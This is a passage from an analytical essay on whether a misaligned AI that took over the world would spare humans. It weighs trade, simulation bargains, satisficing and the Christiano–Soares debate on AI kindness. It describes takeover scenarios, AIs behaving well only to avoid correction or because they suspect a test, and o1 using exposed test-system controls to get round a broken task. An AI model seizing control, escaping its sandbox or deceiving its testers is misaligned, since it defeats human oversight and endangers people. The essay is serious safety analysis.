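If the AI values humans only as a means, the tiny amount of resources needed to spare them after its rivals are gone is enough to decide whether they live. In the invented example from earlier, sparing people takes 1 billionth of an AI's resources directly, and a contest adds a loss of 1,000 billionths. A faction whose human workers are worth 2,000 billionths to it will keep them alive during the war. After it wins and builds robots, the workers are worth nothing to it, so it lets them die, without ill will, to save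 1 billionth of its resources.

The faction in the earlier example, which values people at 5 billionths for their own sake, would use its spare resources to keep them alive once it had no rivals. The argument from slack is right about this faction, but not about the AI that only needed people as workers. Under that AI, people would live longer if the contest never ended.

A single AI could have both motives. If it valued people at 5 billionths for their own sake and another 2,000 billionths for their work, they would survive the war because they were useful, and afterwards because the AI cared about them slightly. This may be the most favourable case for humans, since neither motive alone would protect them both during and after the war.

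### Comparative advantage

Some people hope that humans could always earn a living. The economics writer Noah Smith thought it possible, perhaps even likely, that most people would have well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at every task. He relied on the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which says that two parties can both gain from specialising and trading even if one of them is better at producing everything. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes Smith's passage and disputes it.

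Yudkowsky's example has two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, which each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour and Sylvania needs 50. Freedonia is faster at making both, but its lead is larger in buns. If Freedonia makes all 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, and Sylvania makes the other 45 hot dogs, they can trade and each still have 30 of both, which saves Freedonia one hour and Sylvania five.

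The law of comparative advantage shows that two countries both do better by trading than by ignoring each other, but not that trading is the stronger one's best option. Suppose a farmer grows food worth $10 a day on a hectare of land and needs $4 of it to live. An AI that trades with the farmer gains at most $6 a day. Solar panels on the same hectare would bring in $100 a day. If the farmer owns the land and a court will enforce the title, the AI has to rent it, perhaps for $50 a day, and both come out ahead. If nobody can make the AI pay, it takes the land and gains $94 a day more than it would by trading. The law of comparative advantage is true in both cases, but the farmer is protected only if the title is enforced.

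*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) explains that Ricardo's model assumes each party can choose to be left alone. England and Portugal trade only if both do at least as well as they would on their own. In the post's example, an English dictator conquers Portugal instead. He still has reason to divide the work efficiently between the two countries, but whether the Portuguese benefit depends on his preferences, because their alternative is death. Humans would be in the same position under an AI with no rivals.

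Wages could also fall too low to live on even if the AIs respected property. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* argues that comparative advantage determines who should do which task to maximize output, not what anyone gets paid. If AI workers are cheap and easy to copy, the price of human labour could fall below the price of food. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage in something after the engine arrived, yet the post reports that their numbers have fallen by 40% worldwide since 1890 and by 90% in Europe.

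Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes the blog *Maximum Progress*, argued in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* that people would keep earning. His *What About The Horses?* (2025) answers the objection that AIs could replace people as engines replaced horses. He thinks that engines could fully replace horses but AIs can't fully replace people, and that people, unlike horses, can use new technology and capital to produce more. He also expects humans to own the AIs and spend the profits on things that other humans make. This last reason fails after a takeover. The other two would help only if a hegemon valued what people could make more than what it could do with their land.

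In the debate under *Comparative advantage and AI*, one participant argued that trade usually fails because the parties can't coordinate, not because one is more powerful, and that people would make deals with mosquitoes if mosquitoes could keep them. Another answered that people will soon be able to kill every mosquito and might do so even if they could trade with them. On this view, people hold back mainly because they have some love of nature and animals, a terminal preference that would protect mosquitoes even if they had nothing to trade.

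### A hegemon that stops when it has enough

Humans could also survive if the winner had no use for their sunlight. An AI that wanted only a few gigawatts for its own computers would lose nothing by leaving the rest of the Sun's output alone, so *c* would be close to zero, and even slight concern for people would be enough for it to let them live. Researchers call an agent that stops at "good enough" a *satisficer*, and one that always chooses the option that gives it the most of what it wants a *maximiser*.

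Yudkowsky doubts that AI companies will build satisficers, because their training methods reward persistence. He cites an incident from OpenAI's tests of its 2024 model o1. Testers asked the model to break into a computer and retrieve a secret string of text, but the target computer failed to start. The model scanned the network, found that someone had left open the controls of the system running the test, and used them to start a copy of the target that printed the secret. OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcing chains of reasoning that led to correct answers, which taught it to notice errors and look for other ways forward. Yudkowsky thinks any training on harder and harder problems will teach the same behavior.

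He also argues that the market would replace an easygoing AI. If one escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. The argument is weaker if the easygoing AI is already a hegemon, because it could stop anyone from building a replacement. But an easygoing AI is unlikely to become a hegemon unless taking control of the world were the easiest way to be left alone.

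In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a satisficer to a very lazy person who finds an easy way to create a hard-working mind to do all their work. A lazy AI would likewise have no objection to building a maximiser, or to turning itself into one.

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong gave a more formal version. His satisficer is satisfied once the expected number of paperclips reaches a target. A paperclip maximiser produces at least as many on average as any other agent with the same abilities. So if the satisficer has any plan that reaches the target, it can also reach the target by becoming a maximiser. If the plan is complicated and self-modification is easy, becoming a maximiser takes less effort than carrying out the plan itself.

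One of Armstrong's readers invented a game show in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally, the satisficer, has a target of an expected 9 paperclips. She tosses a coin, and if she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she turns them down. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, because 9 is enough, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. A maximiser would turn down the 9 and could expect 9 before the toss, so Sally has to become one before she tosses the coin.

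The best answer, which several other readers gave in different forms, is to limit what the agent wants rather than how it chooses. If paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing to Sally, she expects 8.5 paperclips' worth of value whichever way she plays, so she has no reason to change. She also has a reason not to become an ordinary maximiser, which would risk her 9 paperclips for a small chance of billions.

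Armstrong regarded such an agent as a maximiser whose utility has an upper bound, and warned that it might obsessively count the paperclips it already had. If nine paperclips are all that matter, an AI could use a whole star to raise its confidence that they exist from 99.99% to 99.999%. Readers suggested adding a penalty for using resources, so that at some point more certainty isn't worth the penalty. It would have to cover whatever the AI's servants and successors used, or the AI could avoid it by delegating.

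Game-playing programs provide some evidence that a capable system can pass up further gains once it is sure of winning. Yudkowsky pointed to Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn, and argued that an equally strong version that let you take a few would be harder to build. Commenters replied with AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's best players. The professional player Michael Redmond noticed that when AlphaGo was sure of winning, it often gave up points carelessly and won by the smallest possible margin. Its developers had trained it only to win, regardless of the margin. But AlphaGo is careless only after its opponent has no chance of winning. An AI that behaved the same way would compete relentlessly until nobody could threaten it, and might then leave many resources unused, perhaps including Earth.

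Whether an AI with no rivals would use spare resources to keep humans alive depends on all of its aims. Yudkowsky expects training to give an AI about a hundred different wants, and he expects that more energy could always satisfy at least one of them a little better. That one would be enough to make the AI want all of the Sun's energy. This seems to me the strongest part of his reply, because an AI would be content with less only if every one of its aims had a limit, including its wish to be safe from humans.

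Many human drives have limits. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares some unintended AI preferences with hunger, which takes few resources to satisfy and doesn't prevent anyone from being a good person. But people who have eaten soon want other things, and some of those wants have no obvious limit.

Developers could try to train AIs to be easygoing. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a well-funded international project could penalise an AI for trying too hard, but they predict this would produce only a "surface patch". They don't expect the laziness to last once the AI is clever enough to cure cancer and can modify itself. Nobody has tested this prediction, and experiments on game-playing programs can't settle it because those programs can't redesign themselves.

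### When a means becomes an end

An AI that kept humans alive because they were useful could come to care about them for their own sake, as a nephew who visits his aunt for her house might grow fond of her over ten years. If looking after people is always useful during training, an AI that works this out each time will behave exactly like one that simply wants to look after them. Training rewards both equally, and the direct wish may be simpler to learn because it takes less calculation.

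Hunger is a human example of a means becoming an end. Evolution gave people an appetite because animals that ate enough had more offspring, but people enjoy dinner whether or not they want children. They also crave things like sugar, which aren't always good for them. An AI with a habit of helping people could likewise come to want something associated with their welfare, such as messages of thanks.

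War between AIs might have a benefit that the earlier argument about training left out. A faction that relied on human allies would keep training its systems to protect them, and those systems might still want to protect humans after the alliance ended. But a faction that saw humans only as obstacles would train its systems to harm them.

We can't tell from an AI's ordinary good behaviour whether it cares about humans as an end or as a means. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI could act nicely 95% of the time for many reasons that give no assurance it will treat humans well later. A commenter on LessWrong described a man with no altruistic impulses who obeys the law because prison and a bad reputation would hurt him. He looks like a decent citizen, except that he probably doesn't give anonymously to charity.

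A test of whether an AI cares about humans as an end has to look for kindness that can't benefit the AI. Experimenters could convince an AI that nobody is watching, give it a less resource-intensive replacement for the people it has been looking after, and see whether it keeps looking after them. They could also ask it to design its successor and check whether the successor still protects people who have stopped being useful. Failing these tests would be much stronger evidence than passing them, because an AI that suspects a test has an instrumental reason to behave well, and more capable AIs will presumably be better at suspecting tests.

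Yudkowsky says we can't conclude that his readers' unambitious friends wouldn't want the universe, because nobody has ever offered it to them. Likewise, we can't conclude that AIs that are kind now would stay kind if they had uncontested control over people they no longer needed, because no AI has yet been in that position.

A very weak preference would also be hard to detect even if the AI believed that the situation was real. The hegemon in the argument from slack needs to care only enough to give up about a billionth of its resources. A billionth of an hour-long experiment is 3.6 microseconds. An AI with this preference would behave like one with no concern for humans, unless sparing people took almost none of its resources.

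## Reasons to spare humans that could survive victory

Winning a war on Earth would end most of the uses an AI faction has for people, but someone beyond the AI's reach might still want humans alive. If they would give the AI more of what it wants in return, even an AI that cares nothing for people has an instrumental preference for sparing them. What they give adds to *v* in the earlier inequality, whether or not the AI has rivals.

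Some writers have addressed this argument to AIs directly. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) told a future unfriendly AI that exterminating humanity was not in its interest. Chakrabarti (2025) published a similar letter, updating one from 2023 by James Miller and three co-authors, and hopes it will end up in training data. Its reasons for sparing humans involve aliens, humans in other branches of reality, and whoever might be running the AI in a simulation.

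### Aliens who might pay

An AI that spreads out from Earth may eventually meet a civilisation spreading from elsewhere. In the LessWrong post *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) guessed that the nearest one is at least 100 million light years away, because if such civilisations were more common, one would already have conquered Earth. If both sides travelled at nearly the speed of light, they would meet after at least 50 million years. Some of the aliens might pity a species that had lost its planet to its own machines, and trade with the AI to get that species back.

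Even if the AI thinks a sale is unlikely, preparing for one is worthwhile if the expected gain exceeds what the AI gives up to have something to sell. A month's delay loses about 25 billion stars, on the earlier estimate. If the AI sees one chance in a million of meeting a buyer, the buyer would have to offer 250,000 galaxies to make that delay worthwhile. Scanning a few thousand brains in passing and storing the scans would give up almost nothing, so a much smaller offer would justify keeping them.

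Aliens might also judge the AI by how it had treated humans. Chakrabarti suggests that they could detect a past extermination, perhaps because they had picked up Earth's radio signals, and would then trust the AI less. This would matter if the two sides needed a treaty. But the AI could keep a small, healthy human population for show. And if most species lose control of their AIs, many of the aliens will themselves be AIs that exterminated their makers.

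Chakrabarti also suggests that a dominant AI might spare its makers to establish a norm that creations don't destroy their creators, since it couldn't supervise its own successors in outposts millions of light years away. This reason seems weak, because an AI able to choose what its successors want could give them the rule directly, and successors that ignored the rule would be unlikely to follow the example.

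### Trade without contact

*Acausal trade* is cooperation between agents who can reason about each other but never communicate. Suppose Ann and Ben live on planets too far apart to exchange messages. Ann wants more oak trees in the universe, and Ben wants more songbirds, but oaks grow best on Ben's planet and songbirds thrive on Ann's. If each can predict the other well, and each will help only if the other would, then both get more of what they want when Ann raises songbirds and Ben plants oaks.

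In the version relevant here, Ann is a human civilisation that kept control of its AI, and Ben is an AI that took over. The humans make something the AI likes, such as paperclips, and the AI leaves the humans in its own world alive. Many of these proposals place the two in different *Everett branches*. In Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum physics, which many physicists don't accept, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in a separate branch of reality.

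This trade works only if the AI cares about what happens in places it can never visit, and it also depends on how the AI makes decisions. Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its action will cause, and Ben's oaks cause nothing on Ann's planet. Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, Ben should also consider how his way of deciding affects accurate predictions about him. *On Functional Decision Theory*, by a philosopher who refereed their paper for a journal, argues that the theory is wrong. Nobody knows which kind of reasoning a newly victorious AI would use.

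### Matolcsi's simulations

Matolcsi wanted an argument that would also persuade an AI with no interest in acausal trade. His proposal has these premises:

1. Some human civilisation keeps control of its AI and comes to own a large part of its universe.
2. People there spend a little of their wealth simulating many societies on the verge of building powerful AI, so convincingly that an AI that has only just taken over can't tell it is in a simulation.
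3. If a simulated AI prevents anyone from building dangerous rivals, otherwise leaves people unharmed, and rewrites itself so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, the simulators give it 10 real planets.
4. If it harms people, or starts testing whether it is in a simulation before it has rewritten itself, it gets at most a server to run on.
5. Simulated takeovers outnumber real ones, so an AI that has just taken over should think it is probably in a simulation.
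6. Leaving Earth alone loses the AI one planet if its world is real.

Therefore an AI with almost any aim should spare humans, and with these numbers it doesn't have to think that a simulation is likely. If *p* is the probability that it is in one, it expects to gain 10*p* planets and lose 1 − *p* by sparing them, so it should do so whenever *p* is above one in eleven. Once it has rewritten itself to follow this rule, it can conquer everything else. It may eventually become sure that its world is real, but by then it can't break the rule.

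Matolcsi made up the figure of 10 planets, and he accepts that delay might lose the AI far more than one planet. He put the loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in 100 million of the reachable universe, allowing for aliens who are expanding towards us. The simulators would have to offer the AI more than that. He calculated that if the people now alive ended up dividing the universe equally, 80 of them would have enough between them to do so.

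Matolcsi was replying to Soares's essay *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, which imagines someone who hopes to get half the universe from an AI and then reward it with simulations run with resources from that half. The AI would end up with, say, 51% of the universe when it could have had all of it. This objection doesn't apply to Matolcsi's proposal, which asks for only one planet and would use resources from worlds that the AI never won. Soares also saw no reason why simulators would reward an AI for being nice to humans. Matolcsi answered that the descendants of a species like ours would be the most obvious people to simulate this moment in history.

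In the discussion under the post, Soares argued that the simulations make no difference. An AI that maximizes paperclips across all of reality doesn't need to guess which copy of itself it is. It compares the paperclips it loses in the worlds it wins with those that humans make for it in the worlds they win. Matolcsi agreed that, for such an AI, a million simulations with a reward of 10 planets each are equivalent to one with a reward of 10 million. He wanted many simulations in case the first AI to take over reasoned less neatly, as most people do.

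Soares thought the plan would amount to a threat against an AI that cares only about its own experiences, and that a sensible agent ignores threats. Matolcsi replied that he would punish nobody, since even an AI that refused would get its server.

Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, pointed out that a victorious AI could also run simulations, and reward copies of itself for ignoring humans. If humans had only a tiny chance of winning, the AI could put far more resources into this than they could. Matolcsi thought the rewards would take most of the resources, and that an AI wouldn't give up as much for one planet as humans would for Earth. He was more worried that an AI might dismiss the idea of simulators altogether, as many shrewd people do.

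### Whether the survivors could pay

Without the simulations, the argument depends on how many worlds humans win and what they would give up. Suppose humans keep control in a share *q* of worlds, and the AI wins the rest. Sparing people loses the AI a share *c* of its universe, and the surviving humans pay it a share *w* of theirs. An AI that values every galaxy equally accepts if

*q* × *w* > (1 − *q*) × *c*

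For a month's delay, *c* is one part in 60 billion, and the least the survivors can offer is as follows.

| Share of worlds where humans keep control | Share of the survivors' wealth needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 part in 60 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 part in 60 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 part in 60,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 part in 60 |
| 1 in 60 billion | Everything |

The survivors can be very rare and still offer enough for the bargain to work. Soares thought they might be much rarer than this table allows. He pointed out that our giving humanity a 20% chance of success doesn't mean that humans succeed in 20% of branches. An engineer may be unsure whether a bridge will hold, but if the steel is too thin, the bridge falls in practically every branch. If humanity's failure is like that, the branches where the same people survive could be extremely rare. He put the limit at the odds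 of 75 coin tosses all landing the right way. If survivors were any rarer, they couldn't trade for even one star for their lost relatives. But the AI loses far more than a star by waiting a month, so a bargain for living people on Earth fails beyond about 36 tosses.

Greenblatt and Matolcsi answered that small accidents can matter a great deal, since quantum events can influence which child a couple conceives. If Soares's own work lowers the risk of takeover by one part in 10 billion, then chance events around the time of his conception could change the odds by about that much, which is far more than 75 coin tosses would allow. Soares agreed that 75 tosses were probably plenty if the branches split 50 years ago, but his best guess was that they weren't enough to save a doomed world starting from now.

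Branches that split off longer ago contain more survivors, but those survivors have more lost worlds to rescue and less reason to choose ours. Soares had also argued that survivors couldn't tell which lost civilisations had really existed, and would waste resources on imaginary ones. Matolcsi privately persuaded him that this was wrong, because survivors could watch for real species in their own universe that were about to lose control of an AI, and rescue those. An AI that can't tell whether such a survivor is watching does better by accepting the deal.

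Soares still thought this amounted to selling humans to nearby aliens, and that we should expect the results to be weird rather than nice.

Greenblatt prefers to think of the trade as insurance. Young civilisations don't yet know whether they will keep control of their AIs, so they would all benefit from agreeing that those who succeed will rescue those who fail. He guessed that evolved species might end up with half of all resources, and that the scheme could work even if they had only a thousandth. Soares replied that the premiums would be high because members tend to fail for the same reasons.

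### Whether the survivors would want to

Trading with the AI means making paperclips on planets that could have held happy people. A civilisation that only wants as many good lives as possible would refuse, because it would have to give up several planets to save one. Soares added that one large universe might be more than twice as good as two small ones, because people enjoy each other's company. Another commenter said that he might rather recreate Earth in his own universe than trade to save one elsewhere.

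Matolcsi is willing to give up resources because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. But he expects to feel this less strongly after a million years of safety, so he wanted to commit himself now. Wei Dai, another commenter, asked why his future self would keep the promise, and compared it to a child's vow to spend all his adult money on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thought that a grown man might well keep a vow to spend one 100-millionth of his money on them.

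The trade doesn't need everyone to feel this way. If humans and the AI are equally likely to end up in control, and sparing humans only delays the AI by a month, one person in 60 billion with an average share of the wealth could pay. This seems to me the best reason to take the argument seriously, though it assumes that individuals will still have wealth and be free to use it unwisely.

Other bidders may want the AI to do something else with Earth. Soares imagined an AI in another doomed branch offering two planets of paperclips for one planet of staples. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt mentions the worse possibility that someone might reward an AI for harming people, as a threat against those who care about them, but he thinks this is unlikely.

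### Why the estimates differ so much

When a reader asked, Greenblatt guessed that 60% of his hope came from trade and 40% from AIs being slightly kind, though he wasn't sure. In the Redwood Research notes, he gives an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive, from any source, to keep humans alive. He has put the chance of slight kindness alone at a little over 50%, so rejecting every kind of trade would lower the 85% to roughly that.

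One commenter on the notes found the reasoning sensible but reached very different numbers. He put no more than 10 to 15% on an AI caring even a little. That included about 1% for the AI's own preferences, 1% for trade with humans in other branches, and 5 to 10% for aliens, whether or not the AI ever met them.

Their disagreement over human branches is the same as their disagreement over coin tosses. The commenter expected humanity's failure to be so overdetermined that survivors would have almost nothing to bargain with. Greenblatt is less sure, and thinks more competent aliens could bargain for our survival even if every species like ours failed.

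The commenter and Greenblatt disagree about aliens because they imagine different kinds of kindness. The commenter thought many aliens would have to be sad about the deaths of humans in particular, even if a trillion happy beings lived elsewhere. Greenblatt thinks it's enough if a tiny fraction of them spend a modest share of their wealth on saving humans. People sometimes show concern for particular individuals, as when they spend millions to rescue a few trapped miners although the same money could save more lives elsewhere. But humans are only one evolved species, and we can't tell whether this concern would last once a species is rich and has thought about it for a million years.

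### What the payment would buy

An AI that spares humans only because someone will give it something in return would do the least that satisfies the other party. If aliens might arrive in 50 million years, it could store brain scans and not run them until the trade. Greenblatt counts people as dead if their scans are never run. He also thinks running some of them would take so few resources that any motive at all would be enough.

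An AI is likely to keep people alive only for a buyer who insists on it. Matolcsi published his terms so that a future AI could find them. He offers 10 planets if the AI leaves people alone on Earth, with a deduction for everyone it killed while taking over, and another 10 if it improves Earth in ways the inhabitants don't mind. He offers 2 if only some people survive in freedom, or if the AI kills everyone but runs them as uploads his advisers judge to be conscious.

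Distant friends might also avoid the trouble of bargaining with the AI. Soares suggested that they could instead simulate the people it killed and let them wake up somewhere safe. This would count as survival only if a copy in another universe is the same person.

### Why a faction might not be able to accept

The buyers are outside the contest, so they make the same offer to a hegemon and to a faction at war, but the faction would lose far more by accepting. In the earlier example of two factions that double their industry every month, a faction that paused alone for a month lost a sixth of the universe. To cover that loss, the survivors would have to give up a sixth of everything they own, even if humans keep control in half of all worlds. They could compensate a hegemon for the same month with one part in 60 billion of what they own, 10 billion times less.

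Matolcsi's terms also assume that the AI has already won. They require it to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, which a faction can't do while it is fighting rivals. An AI can rewrite itself never to harm people, but that promise protects no one if a rival then destroys the AI. Matolcsi doesn't expect the planets offered under these terms to prevent violence during a takeover, because they are negligible compared with a better chance of winning the universe.

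Greenblatt noted that an AI has to make the largest sacrifices for humans during the takeover and just after it, before it is good at predicting distant civilisations. An AI with no rivals left can leave people alone while it thinks, but one that still has rivals has to decide at once.

Factions could still accept payment from outside under a treaty to pause together. Kindness might be limited to one faction, but all of them would have the same reason to want the payment.

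## Whether a misaligned AI would care about humans at all

If nobody outside an AI's reach offers it anything in return for sparing people, their survival depends on the AI wanting them alive for their own sake. The argument from slack requires only that the AI care enough to spend a billionth of its resources on them, and Christiano thinks a misaligned AI may well care that much. Yudkowsky and Soares think it very probably won't. Christiano and Soares debated the question at length in 2023.

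Christiano pointed out that many people like having cows around, as they might like a painting, but also care a little whether actual cows get what cows want. He called this second attitude kindness. Soares thought that word had too many other associations, so he used *pseudokindness* to mean caring, even minutely, that weaker agents who already exist get what they want. Christiano measured kindness by the share of its resources that an agent would spend on it.

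### The one example we have

Humans are the only powerful minds anyone has observed, and Christiano thinks it safe to say that they would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on giving weak creatures what they want. He read Yudkowsky and Soares as 90% confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. If so, they must be confident that AIs will be at least a million times less kind than humans.

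A single example can be strong evidence. Suppose that either nine in ten powerful minds are slightly kind or only one in a thousand is, and you start out 99% sure that kindness is rare. Then you meet one powerful mind, picked at random, and it is kind. This is 900 times as likely if kindness is common, so you should now be about 90% sure that it is. Soares summarized Christiano as reasoning similarly that the human case suggests a chance of around 50% that the next mind is kind, and that arguments about the peculiarities of human history might reduce that to 10% but not to 0.1%.

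The calculation depends on humans being a random pick from a pool that also contains AIs. One objection is that humans chose to ask about kindness after seeing that they have it. Any species could notice something odd about itself, such as a taste for ice cream, and wrongly expect other minds to share it. Christiano answered that humans would ask about kindness even if they weren't kind, because every species that builds a powerful AI will wonder whether the AI is going to kill it.

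Humans may still be a poor guide to AIs, even if they are typical of the species that build them. Building an AI takes millions of people working together, so the species that do it may be unusually sociable. An AI doesn't need a sociable history to be powerful.

Christiano's other main argument is about how many things an agent wants. People have a great many drives that don't fit together neatly. If an AI is like that too, each drive is another chance for a little kindness to get in. Yudkowsky himself expects an AI to have about a hundred wants. If each has an independent 1% chance of being kind towards weaker creatures, the chance that at least one is kind is

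1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If an AI had 100 wants, each with an independent one in a thousand chance of being kind to humans, the chance that at least one was kind would be about 10%. With a one in ten thousand chance for each, it would be about 1%. A kind want wouldn't have to be prominent, since a hundredth of the AI's concern is 10 million times more than a billionth.

The argument depends heavily on the wants being independent. If all hundred came out of the same training and lean the same way about people, they amount to a single chance that the AI cares about humans. Christiano acknowledged that the argument gets stronger as the wants become less correlated, but nobody knows how correlated an AI's wants would be.

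### A long list of accidents

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe kindness as a "glorious accident". Our ancestors needed to predict other apes, and each could use its own brain as a model of theirs. So evolution gave them a way to pretend to be someone else. The pretence affects the pretender's own feelings, which is why people wince when they see someone drop a rock on their own toe. An AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it can't use this shortcut and has to learn about people as something unlike itself.

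Yudkowsky and Soares add that friendship, romance and family love blurred into general goodwill because our ancestors weren't yet clever enough to work out explicitly whom they would benefit from helping. Aliens who were better at mathematics might have evolved exact instincts about kinship instead, and helped siblings more than cousins and strangers not at all. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that a cultural accident, the belief in souls equal before God, played a real part in ending most slavery. They would be sad but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us, and they consider an AI much less likely to care than an alien. They compare expecting kindness in AIs to expecting a robot's arm to contain blood because every arm you have seen does.

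*niceness is unnatural* similarly argues that a mind can get the benefits our ancestors got from kindness without being kind, and that a mind that differed from ours in the details would probably end up with something we wouldn't recognise as nice.

Yudkowsky gave a longer list of this sort, with about ten reasons humans became kind, including that people needed to trade favours, couldn't keep exact track of them, and tended to be allied with whoever lived nearby. Christiano replied that the list supported the opposite conclusion. If ten separate things each made humans a bit kinder, then kindness has many sources, and other minds will probably have some of those or some of their own. Humans would look much more exceptional if their kindness had come from a single unlikely cause.

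Whether he is right depends on how the causes combine. Suppose there are ten, and a mind has an independent 50% chance of having each one. If any one cause is enough for a little kindness, all but one in 1,024 minds will have some. If all ten are needed, only one in 1,024 will.

Christiano thought the causes of human kindness were mostly additive, and human behavior suggests he is at least partly right. People who reject religion still wince at a stranger's injury, and people who know how distantly they are related to a stray dog still feed it. A weak preference for human survival also doesn't require the full human version of kindness. But Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that all ten causes come from creatures with similar brains evolving while living together. If that shared origin is necessary, an AI without it would lack all ten.

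An AI could become kind through different causes than humans did, and Christiano listed a few. Developers train models to imitate human writing, much of it by kind people. They reward models for treating users well, and users expect models to at least appear kind. He saw no reason to think these causes are weaker than the ones that shaped our ancestors, who often had more to gain from unkindness than a chatbot does.

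Text imitation also complicates the story about toes. A language model has no toe, but to predict what people write, it has to learn what they say when they are hurt and what a sympathetic friend says back. The same network then writes the model's own replies. Its machinery for representing people is therefore closely connected from the start to its machinery for deciding what to do, though not through the human shortcut. The two sides disagree about whether that connection produces concern or only an excellent impression of it.

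### What training adds and what it removes

In his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Joe Carlsmith argues that evolution couldn't make people want to spread their genes as such, because people had no concept of genes until recently. But language models learn what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean before developers start shaping their behaviour, so training can give them motives based on those concepts. He adds that fairly basic methods have produced good behaviour that often carries over to new situations. He thinks people who treat a chatbot's bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should also take its good behaviour into account.

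Carlsmith doesn't conclude that AIs will have human motives. A system can know what kindness is without being moved by it, and he thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current models would look strange if we understood them. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* makes a much stronger claim, that superintelligent AI will by default be indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies unless someone invents new techniques. It maintains this even though humans and language models appear to be counterexamples.

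The objection Christiano himself found compelling is about timing. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were not yet smart enough to calculate when kindness was to their advantage. A general feeling of goodwill was a decent rule of thumb, and by the time people could make that calculation, evolution had little time left to remove the feeling. Developers, however, keep training an AI after it becomes clever. Once the AI can work out for itself when helping someone earns reward, a feeling of goodwill adds nothing in those cases and loses reward in all the others. Continued training should then remove it.

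Christiano thought this argument works only if kindness is a disadvantage during training, and it often isn't. A model that answers questions about chemistry doesn't score lower for caring about the person asking. Most training tasks don't offer a choice between protecting somebody and scoring higher. Some do, and such tasks are probably more common when developers train agents to run businesses, win negotiations or find weaknesses in other people's computers.

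As with rivalry between factions, continued training should remove strong concern for humans wherever it gets in the way. It should have almost no direct effect on very weak concern, because that rarely changes what an agent does.

Training also wouldn't preserve such a weak concern for humans. Christiano said that whether an AI has it depends mostly on accidental features of how minds form. A trace of concern might survive a billion further updates to the network, or unrelated learning might overwrite it. He took this as a reason to rely on the human example rather than on theories about selection. It is also a reason not to be very confident either way.

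Readers of the exchange noticed that Christiano tends to picture an AI that learned a slightly wrong version of what its developers rewarded, while Yudkowsky and Soares tend to picture one that formed an unrelated aim early on and behaved well only to avoid correction. The first AI probably kept some concern for people, since the developers were rewarding behaviour that helps people. We can't infer what the second AI wants from its good behaviour. This difference explains much of the gap between their estimates.

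A clever AI will also reconsider its own aims. One participant thought that human ideas such as "preference" and "existing agent" might stop making sense to it after enough reflection, as the idea of owing something to the gods has for many people. Another replied that an AI with even slight kindness would foresee this and guide its own development to stay kind. This seems plausible if the AI's concern for humans is strong, but an AI with very weak concern would have little reason to do so.

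### Hostile and strange preferences

Christiano set aside AIs that are spiteful towards people or have other strong preferences incompatible with human survival. But the argument from many drives also applies to these preferences, since each drive that could make an AI slightly kind to people could also make it want something else from them.

One commenter observed that even if people spend more than a millionth of their resources on what animals want, they spend far more on eating animals. A cow benefits from a farmer's affection only if it outweighs the farmer's interest in beef. So *v* in the earlier inequality has to be how much the AI wants people to survive, minus how much it wants to use them in ways that conflict with their survival.

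Training could plausibly leave an AI with an odd interest in people. An AI that came to want messages of thanks, for instance, might find it easier to produce a person who always gives thanks than a person with opinions. It might also come to dislike being interrupted or corrected, which humans do. These are guesses, but they require only that the AI learned the wrong lesson from extensive contact with people, not that it is malicious.

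A secure AI can act on these wishes as freely as on kind ones.

| The AI's overall wish | While rivals threaten it | Once it is secure |
|---|---|---|
| Has no preference about people | They die if they are in the way | They die, because sparing them takes resources |
| Slightly wants them alive | They die if sparing them lets a rival get ahead | They live |
| Wants them gone | They die | They die |
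| Wants to keep them for some use that they would hate | They probably die, because it can't spare the resources to keep them | They live, possibly in conditions worse than death |

If the AI wants to keep people for something they would hate, having no rivals makes the outcome worse for them. The premise that people would fare better under a hegemon therefore requires that slight kindness be likely, and much more likely than a wish to use or hurt people. How much more likely depends on how bad that use or harm would be. Training on human text and for helpful behaviour favours kindness, since developers reward helping people far more often than hurting them, but if an AI has taken over the world, its training went wrong somewhere.

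### What today's models prefer

Researchers have begun to measure what language models prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed pairs of them to 23 models and asked which implied state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question several times and swapped the order of the options.

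They then gave each outcome *x* an average value μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), chosen so that the chance of a model preferring *x* to *y* is as close as possible to

Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) ÷ √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the two averages are equal, the model picks each option half the time. If they differ by one unit of the combined spread, it picks the better one 84% of the time. The formula fitted larger models better, so their answers looked more like those of someone with settled preferences. The largest models gave circular answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, less than 1% of the time.

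The researchers also asked about numbers of lives. For each group of people they fitted a curve

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

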